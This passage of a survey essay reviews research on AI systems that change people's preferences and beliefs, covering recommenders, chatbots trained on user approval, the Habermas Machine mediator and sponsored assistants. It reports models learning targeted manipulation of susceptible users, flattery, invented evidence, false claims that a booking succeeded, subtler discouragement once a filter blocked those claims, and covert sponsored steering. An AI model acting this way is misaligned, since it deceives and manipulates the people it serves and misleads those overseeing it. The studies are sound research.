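Here u(t) is the user's present taste, u(0) is their initial taste, and n(t) is the taste they would have had by then on a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender. A system that gets someone to love what they used to hate scores higher when judged by u(t) and lower when judged by u(0).

| Scored by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Reinforcement learning, penalty |
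|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

These systems had "oracle" training, practising on the simulated users themselves. The unpenalised reinforcement learner scored best when judged by the preferences it had produced, but slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences, much as the thermostat assistant did with Peter. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent and raised the score based on initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. The penalised systems were trained on the total, so their high totals mainly show that the training worked.

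### What a company would have to know

A real company can see the lists it shows users and what they click, but not their tastes. To imitate this position, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 records of simulated users' choices, each ten steps long, and used it to infer the tastes behind those choices. They then trained recommenders on the network's imitation of the users. The penalty still helped, as the penalised system's total was 15.52 and the unpenalised system's was 3.36 when judged by the simulated users' true preferences.

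The network's estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than double the true figure. The network still ranked the two systems correctly, but its estimate was far too favourable for the system that a company would most need a warning about. With real users, the company would have no true figure to check the estimate against.

Inferring tastes from clicks also requires a formula for how tastes produce clicks. The researchers gave the network the right formula, and a wrong one did only limited damage in a test, but nobody has the right formula for real people. No one can observe what a particular user would have come to want without the recommender, and a feed of random items is a crude substitute because it may also change people. The penalty also applies to any change the designer has not listed as safe, including changes the user would welcome.

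Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a system trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people. They add that real people's preferences may shift because of their beliefs about the world, but the simulated users only form beliefs about what the feed will show next.

### Polarising users in order to please them

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define "user tampering" as a recommender influencing its users' opinions in order to increase later engagement. To detect it, they compare the policy a system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect what users later want. If the two policies ever differ, the system exploits user tampering. The baseline for the influence incentive in the previous section is instead a system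 that does nothing.

Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, a simplified version of what some studies of social media have found. Each such article makes a left-wing or right-wing user more likely to click their own side's articles, up to a 75 percent chance.

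The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the other side, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half, it switched to articles from the user's own side and collected the extra clicks. It did the same with partisan users it had not been trained on. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it showed articles that matched that user's existing taste.

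A much cruder policy got about as much engagement. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Repeated training still kept producing the polarising policy, and a company that looked only at engagement would have had no reason to notice which of the two it was running.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A chatbot can make arguments to users, whereas a recommender can only choose what to show them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models, in most settings the same Llama model, played the users and gave the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the model to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer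 like the worst-rated ones, then used the updated model in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In two of the four settings, the users already knew what they wanted. Some told a therapy chatbot that they longed to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Others asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to encourage the first group and agree with the second, however extreme their views, so it did not have to change anyone's preferences.

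In the third setting, simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers had designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and then gave better ratings, a set-up they call unrealistic.

In the fourth setting, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool was broken. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The trained model sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through, and sometimes cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user was sure about New York in this weather. The system can't book the flight the user wants, but the conflict disappears if the user stops wanting it. This is the closest the study comes to reconciling goals by changing what the user wants, although a count of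 discouraging remarks doesn't measure whether a traveller would lose the wish to go.

None of this required long-term planning, because the conversations lasted one or two steps. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

Most people wouldn't thank a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. The background notes described one group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the other as independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. A model that could tell the groups apart earned the highest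 reward, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the 98 percent, and encouraging no one would have given up the extra approval of the 2 percent.

The targeting continued when the notes no longer described anyone as gullible. But it depended on susceptible users being recognisable from their background, and the researchers had built that link into the experiment. Any claim about how many real users are susceptible, or how recognisable they are, is still an assumption.

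Safeguards did less than the researchers expected. Making standard safety examples up to 75 percent of the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on those tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. But in the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations and the model began discouraging people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

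### Winning customers, voters and followers

So far, each simulated user has dealt with a single system. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete for an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two statements for an election candidate or two social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played 20 people with different biographies, who explained their reactions and picked a favourite. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winning ones. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

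| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

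"Deceptive" here means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and producing disinformation in the other two, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The models had been told to stay truthful.

Success and deception did not always rise together. Qwen became more deceptive in sales but barely more successful, and Llama gained more followers while fabricating less. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 23 deceptive pitches in 1,024 to about 27.

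El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win, and misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections again increased. Election disinformation did not change on average. They conclude that some of the harm depends on how the audience is described.

In this experiment, the simulated people keep the same tastes throughout, so a shopper who comes to think, wrongly, that a watch case is silicone has a false belief but still wants the same things as before.

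### Results from 2026

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger rise in fabrication, in a setting where fabrication is easier to check. The researchers gave models the evidence from historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey and had them argue for conviction before a simulated juror. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting. When the juror started at 10 percent, training raised the average increase from 49 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 37 to 86 for another. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six.

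Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related mathematical account of flattery, in which training on human ratings increases flattery when flattering answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model already tends to give.

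Wei and colleagues also tried several remedies. A model trained to recognise invented evidence did so almost perfectly, but it still used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Deducting points for each forbidden tactic more than halved their use, but the models became only moderately more persuasive than before training. The best results came from combining the deduction with guidance and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model.

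Unlike the recommender penalty, this deduction does not require knowing what the juror would have thought otherwise, because it targets the method of persuasion. It would not stop a system from changing people's views a great deal by honest means. It also depends on the judge to identify forbidden tactics, and here the same language model played both judge and juror.

The persuaders were again small models, including the Qwen model that El and Zou had used, so the study adds little about the most capable systems. The study also measures beliefs about guilt, not preferences. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) similarly found strategic deception among simulated agents that bargained with each other.

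### From simulated people to real ones

Two cases suggest that approval from real users can reward the wrong behaviour, as simulated approval did. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat model in public use, reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A system trained directly on those ratings can raise its score by flattering people, so the developers now use predicted ratings only to help rank candidate answers. *Position* (2026) notes that OpenAI has withdrawn overly flattering updates.

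El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. Participants compared its product descriptions with those of the untrained version and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in simulation. These stated choices about products don't show whether participants wanted anything different afterwards.

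A simulation can show that an objective rewards influencing people whose preferences change in a specified way, and that ordinary training is enough for a system to learn to do this. It can't show how fast real preferences change. If Carroll and colleagues had simulated users whose tastes never changed, each recommender's score would have been the same under users' initial and shifted preferences. The gap between 7.49 and −0.08 comes from the researchers' chosen rule for how preferences drift, and only measurements on people could show whether the real gap is anywhere near as large.

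## Experiments with AI mediators in group disputes

Researchers can check whether an AI mediator changes people's views by asking for those views before and after mediation. Google DeepMind has done this with thousands of people in the United Kingdom. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator that reads what each member of a small group thinks about a political question and writes a statement for the whole group to endorse. The researchers call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement through free and reasoned discussion.

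They trained the machine to find a compromise between people's opinions. Many of the opinions changed anyway.

### From opinions to a group statement

A group usually has five members, who discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately spends five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons. A language model then drafts 16 candidate statements, and a smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. A voting rule selects the winning statement based on the predicted rankings.

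The machine does this several times to produce a few statements, which the members rate and rank themselves. The same voting rule picks the group's favourite. Each member then privately writes a critique of it, the machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members vote again. Finally, they choose between the best early statement and the best revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

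Both models learned from earlier groups. The writing model practised on statements that participants had rated highly, and the prediction model practised on their rankings. It gives each statement s a score r(s) for each person, and training adjusts the scores to fit the formula

P(the person prefers s to s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(s′) − r(s)))

If two statements have equal scores, the person is equally likely to prefer either. If s scores one point higher, they are about 73 percent likely to prefer it.

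Suppose Maya wants to lower the voting age, Tom wants to keep it at 18, and Ruth is undecided. The machine has three candidate statements. A supports lowering the age now, B supports trying it in local elections first, and C supports keeping it at 18.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | A | B | C |
| Ruth | B | A | C |
| Tom | C | B | A |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ruth and Tom prefer B to A, and Maya and Ruth prefer B to C, so B wins.

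In larger groups, majority preferences can form a circle. Of nine people, six might prefer A to B, seven B to C, and five C to A. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, each as strong as the smallest majority in its chain. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, more than the 5 people who prefer C to A. B beats A through C with a strength of only 5, less than the 6 who prefer A to B, so A wins. The method also stops near-copies from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model may write the same statement several times in slightly different words.

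The result depends on the model correctly predicting how people would rank the statements. If it wrongly predicts that Ruth would rank C first, B second and A third, C beats both others, and the group might never see B. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that such errors may disproportionately affect people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

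This procedure doesn't require Maya, Ruth or Tom to change what they want. But participants in the training groups ranked statements after reading them, so the machine, like a chatbot trained on ratings, could have learned to favour persuasive wording. Nobody can tell from the training data whether a statement fit people's opinions or changed them.

### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time.

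The human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out critiques and revision. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

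Participants preferred the revised statement to the early one in 64 to 68 percent of choices. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. After writing critiques, these participants compared machine-generated statements that used the critiques with ones that did not. They preferred the statements that used the critiques, so the critiques improved the text.

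### How far people's positions moved

Before and after the session, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Taxes are too high" on a seven-point scale. For each group, the researchers subtracted the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

The average score rose by six to nine points across the three main sets of participants. The score rises by 40 when one person in a group of five moves from the smaller side to the larger, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

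This score counts only which side people take, so it stays the same when someone moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree." The score also combines beliefs and preferences. A person who comes to think that taxes are too high may now believe that the government wastes the money, or may care less about the services taxes fund.

Participants also answered questions about their own views after each round. In about 60 percent of cases they reported no change, and in 30 percent they said they had moved closer to the group. But in two thirds of cases they said that the group's final statement expressed their present view better than their own original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants reported no change in their view but still thought the group's statement expressed it better. The machine may have put their view better than they had, or their view may have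 changed without their noticing.

People moved in both directions, but more often towards the majority. The larger side grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the smaller side in 20 to 26 percent.

The statements, meanwhile, moved towards the minority. The researchers measured this with a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They drew a line between the numbers for "agree" and "disagree" and checked where each opinion and statement fell along it. Minority members made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the early statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. The measure is rough, because where someone's written opinion falls on the line explains only about 41 percent of the variation in the positions people reported.

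A dissenter could therefore see more of their view in the final statement while fewer people agreed with them. Researchers who examined only the text would have found a compromise that was generous to minority views and missed the shift in opinion away from them.

### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a group more like the British public, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies. They brought together 200 people who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social and economic background. The participants met online for three one-hour sessions in the spring of 2023. Every small group discussed the same nine questions, and agreement within groups rose again.

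Because the questions were the same, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
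| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence that opinions changed is strongest for prisons and asylum. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the increase could be due to chance.

Expert testimony can't explain these shifts, because the assembly heard none. Support rose both for easier asylum and for national pride, which doesn't suggest that the machine simply pushed people left or right. The researchers also tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no clear relationship, but they measured leaning in the same rough way as they had for minorities, and could have missed a weak effect.

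### Possible causes of the convergence

Participants may have changed their answers in response to other people's reasons, wording the machine had selected because people would agree with it, pressure to conform, or being asked the same question twice.

One control experiment rules out some of these explanations. In it, 372 people wrote opinions and then read and rated each other's, without any group statement. They answered the same questions before and after, and agreement within their groups did not change. So neither repeated questioning nor reading other people's opinions, which usually include reasons, is enough to cause the convergence.

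But this control group also skipped the critiques and the second round of voting. Participants who used the machine spent more effort on each question, and thinking through a critique might change a person's mind regardless of the statement's content.

The experiment with human mediators partly answers this, because it had no critiques either. In the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's, participants' views converged in much the same way. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that the method of mediation may be the cause: a mediator hears from each person privately and then proposes something to everyone. If so, neither the critiques nor any special quality of the machine is needed for views to converge. But the evidence is weak. The researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test, the winning human statements were probably unusually good, and participants in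 those rounds had also read the machine's statement.

The experiments don't show whether good reasons or agreeable wording changed people's positions. A statement might persuade Tom because it explains Maya's reasons better than she did. It might also be so vague that Tom and Maya interpret it differently, both endorse it, and then report positions that fit their endorsement. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly did move further towards the others' original positions, but that would happen in either case. A better test would give some groups the statement chosen for agreement and others a plain summary of the same reasons, then compare their positions.

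Social pressure is also hard to rule out. Participants wrote in private and never spoke to one another, which removes the pressure of a face-to-face argument. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, they almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But a dissenter who reads a statement written on behalf of the group, and knows it has just won a vote, learns where the others stand, and people don't always notice that kind of influence. Researchers could test for it by showing some people the same text but telling them it came from a different group.

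The researchers measured positions immediately after the session, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

### Human deliberation without an AI mediator

People change their minds in discussions without AI too. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers give a representative sample of people balanced information, have them discuss an issue in moderated groups and then ask for their views again. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites Fishkin's finding that about 70 percent of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters. This is hard to compare with the 30 percent of cases in which people said the Habermas Machine had brought them closer to the group, because deliberative polls include briefings and take longer, and the two figures measure different things.

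Discussion can also make a disagreement easier to settle without making it smaller. In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean used data from deliberative polls to study whether people's preferences were single-peaked, which means that the options can be put in a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Maya, Ruth and Tom's preferences are like this, with the trial in local elections in the middle. When everyone's preferences fit the same line, majority votes cannot go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. List and his colleagues found that preferences came closer to being single-peaked after deliberation, although people did not generally agree more about which option was best.

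The Habermas Machine's agreement score would not measure this kind of progress. Tom and Maya could leave a discussion as far apart as before, but with a shared understanding of what they disagree about and which option lies between them.

AI can also moderate without writing anything for the group to endorse. On Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls, people argue with each other directly, and an automated moderator mainly manages the discussion and gives everyone a chance to speak. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators.

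### Whether a mediator should aim for consensus

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) centers his case on the lack of argument between participants in the Habermas Machine. They write and rate alone, and can't question one another, defend a view or answer an objection. He argues that if someone changes position, the cause must be a text that an algorithm selected by predicting what they would find acceptable, rather than an exchange of arguments between equals.

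Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine is built on the assumption that agreement is the goal. It always returns a winning statement, and it fails if nobody can agree on one. A human discussion, however, may succeed by showing that two positions cannot be reconciled. He thinks the machine's makers misread Habermas. Habermas required people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but not to reach it, and he held that any result must remain open to challenge.

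One of his objections is that the machine equates fairness with maximising the group's total satisfaction. This applies less well to the current version. An earlier version from 2022 added up predicted agreement scores, but the current one uses the Schulze method, which considers only the order in which people rank statements, so nobody gains influence by having stronger feelings.

Others share his main worry. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, people lose some autonomy in a discussion when they cannot contest how a system represents them. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to treating political conflict as a technical problem. They would rather strengthen parties,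 trade unions and social movements, which can organise people and openly contest decisions, than have individuals send their opinions to a system owned by Google.

The machine's developers present a more modest aim in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. They first presented the paper in April 2025, before Palomo Hernández's article appeared, so it is not a direct reply, but it addresses many of the same issues. They use "common ground" to mean statements that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. A group statement could say that everyone agrees on one point and disagrees on another. People might also accept a result they dislike as legitimate because the process was fair. The developers describe the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion and say that it should not force opinions to converge.

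The developers concede that people who never meet may not build the trust and empathy that face-to-face discussion can create. But participants can say what they think without worrying how others will react, and many more people can take part. No human mediator could combine a thousand written opinions. The developers suggest dividing a thousand people into 100 groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then combining those statements in two further stages. They warn that in very large groups, a machine that optimises for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. Repeated combining could also hurt minorities, since people outnumbered in every small group might lose some influence at each stage.

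Judging the machine by the modest aim of producing a statement people can accept for the sake of conversation would answer much of the criticism, because they can accept it without changing their positions. But the paper on the 2024 experiments presents reduced disagreement as a benefit, and the machine is trained to produce statements that people endorse, whether or not they understand each other better. A statement that lists unresolved disagreements can win only if participants rank it above one that smooths them over.

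In the control experiment, participants who read each other's unedited opinions did not move closer together. Critics can therefore argue that something other than their fellow citizens' reasons changed people's minds when the AI mediated. The developers can reply that unedited opinions convey reasons poorly and that a mediator helps people understand them. But the control participants also couldn't question each other, so the experiment doesn't show how a real argument would have affected their views.

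Palomo Hernández points out that only the machine's developers had tested it, in experiments they controlled. The developers ask whether people would take part in good faith if a real policy depended on the result. Someone who understood the system might misstate their opinion to influence the predicted rankings, much as a person might ask for a more extreme temperature than they want.

Zaghouani proposes a design that would make endorsement only one of several goals. It would select statements by the score

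α · endorsement + β · coverage + γ · diversity − δ · erasure

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects the main groups of opinions, diversity how well it reflects minority groups, and erasure how far it leaves out important critiques. The participants' representatives would help set the weights α, β, γ and δ before the discussion. Each statement would have to name a conflict that remains unresolved. The system would also trace each part of the text to the people whose contributions shaped it, partly by removing a contribution and checking whether the text changes. Participants could challenge any part that misrepresented them. Nobody has tested whether this works, and adding goals doesn't settle how much agreement should count relative to the other goals.

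### AI representatives

The Habermas Machine still requires people to write, read and vote. Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), lets AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It looks for discussions it seems to know enough to join, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate group statements and may add its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement, and the winner can change whenever someone joins or edits a contribution. At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

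Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on interviewing users about the topic. On a scale where 1 is the most similar, the average similarity within each discussion was 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those based on interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may differ from other users. But the gap suggests that agents sometimes fill in what they don't know about their users with the language model's usual views.

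Agents that report more moderate preferences than people actually hold can make a conflict look smaller even though nobody has compromised or changed their mind. Suppose Joan wants 18 degrees and Peter wants 24, and their agents report 20 and 22. The best setting is still 21, but the system calculates a total dissatisfaction (the sum of squared differences from the setting) of 2 when the true figure is 18.

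Users can correct their agents, and each week the site emails them an example of what their agent has done. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, while others may never have read it.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's voting system did best at producing statements the agents would recognise as their own, but the statements were vague. The judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. Asking a single model to write a specific statement raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether the specific statements still represented the agents. In clear comparisons with a plain summary, one judge preferred the specific statement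 26 percent of the time and the other 87 percent. The evidence that broad agreement produces vague statements therefore looks stronger than the evidence that specific statements represent people badly.

Reading the winning statement may change a user's mind. When that user edits their agent's opinion, the edit alone doesn't show whether they are correcting a mistake or reporting a new view. Low and colleagues suggest asking them which it is. Even then, a user who reports a new view may have been influenced by the statement, something they read elsewhere or the passage of time, and the site has no way to separate these influences.

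## Experiments with assistants that favour a sponsor or a viewpoint

Unlike the Habermas Machine, which was not built to win support for a particular policy, some assistants help their user while also serving someone else's aim, such as selling a book or spreading an opinion. Researchers can study these assistants by randomly assigning people to a version with or without the extra aim. If the two groups then choose or think differently, the extra aim is the cause.

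### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked one in five of the books on offer as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the others.

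Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest told a chatbot what they liked to read and got a row of suggestions they could swipe through. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the sponsored books came first but the chatbot described every book neutrally. In another, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. Two more versions kept that instruction, but in one the researchers added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in the other they told the model to hide what it was doing.

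| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive chatbot that hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

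The researchers asked participants which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the percentage of their answers that were right, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time, so the search page, at 22.4 percent, had almost no effect. The persuasive chatbot's 61.2 percent is better compared with the neutral chatbot's result, because the two chatbots differed only in their instructions. The persuasive instructions led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, and the five models did not differ significantly. If ChatGPT's ads appear beside the answers without influencing them, as OpenAI describes, they resemble the neutral chatbot more than the persuasive one.

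The persuasive chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and almost always praised it highly. But the tactics most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book made the alternatives look worse, either by adding caveats or by describing them too flatly to interest anyone. Tailoring the pitch to the reader was also associated with choosing the sponsored book. The models rarely made things up. Because they picked their tactics to suit each conversation, these associations don't prove which tactics influenced people's choices.

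A caveat about a rival book changes the reader's beliefs, and a flat description changes which books they consider. The reader can therefore end up with a sponsored book even though what they want from a book hasn't changed.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots must have created genuine conviction, because people who had been talked into a book they didn't want would have taken the dollar.

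The experiment's design weakens that inference. For each search, the chatbot received the five books that best matched the request, one of them randomly chosen to be sponsored. Readers who were persuaded therefore usually got a book about as suitable as the one they would otherwise have picked. They had little reason to give it up, whether or not the chatbot had made them want it more.

The researchers then told everyone about the experiment, said which books were sponsored, and offered the dollar again. This resembles telling Joan that the report about the leaking lid was false. In the three persuasive versions, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues call this modest because most people who had kept their book still did. But only about a third had kept it the first time, so the fall amounts to about one in seven of them changing their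 minds.

Some participants may have taken the dollar because they resented the manipulation, even though they still wanted the book. Participants also couldn't swap their book for another at the debriefing. Offering a swap would have better tested whether persuasion had changed how they ranked the books, because the dollar offer only measured how much they valued the one they had.

### "Sponsored" labels

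Sponsored choices were lower with the labels and warning, at 55.5 percent compared with 61.2 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from the labels. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, in January and February 2026.

Even with labels, the average detection score was only 35.1 percent. Debriefing affected people who had seen the labels as much as those who had not, although it told them less that was new. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people knew a book was sponsored but did not realise that the chatbot's arguments for it were part of the promotion. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

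When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent to promote the sponsored books, it described the other books more fairly, and sponsored choices fell by about 20 points. They were still well above the level with the neutral chatbot, and only 14.6 percent of participants reported any bias, down from 22.3 percent.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, found that people often overlook ads in a chatbot's answers. They gave 179 people a general-purpose chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Even when the ads were labelled, about half the participants didn't notice them. People found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but labels made the chatbot seem less trustworthy. Few people clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. The study measured what people thought of the chatbot,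 so it doesn't show whether the ads changed what they wanted to buy.

### Steering people between two products

An earlier experiment came closer to measuring a preference. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had participants make a hypothetical choice between two products after talking with an assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant asked participants what they were looking for and subtly promoted one of the products. The researchers varied which product it promoted and told it not to lie.

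About 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. This estimate comes from comparing groups, since nobody made the choice twice. Participants also rated the promoted product 19 percent more attractive. These ratings show that the assistant did more than draw attention to one product, but they could reflect new beliefs about it rather than a new preference.

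In this experiment, 61 percent of participants noticed the steering, far more than in the book experiment. Favouritism may be easier to spot when there are only two products. The assistant still influenced those who noticed, though somewhat less than the rest.

### Writing assistants that take sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that helped them finish their sentences and that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

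Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on a total of 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Another group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

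On a five-point scale, people who used the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. The tool also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. An earlier version of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence.

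The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggestions. These users chose to reject them, so they may have differed from the others from the start. But if the result holds, rejecting the suggestions isn't enough to avoid their influence.

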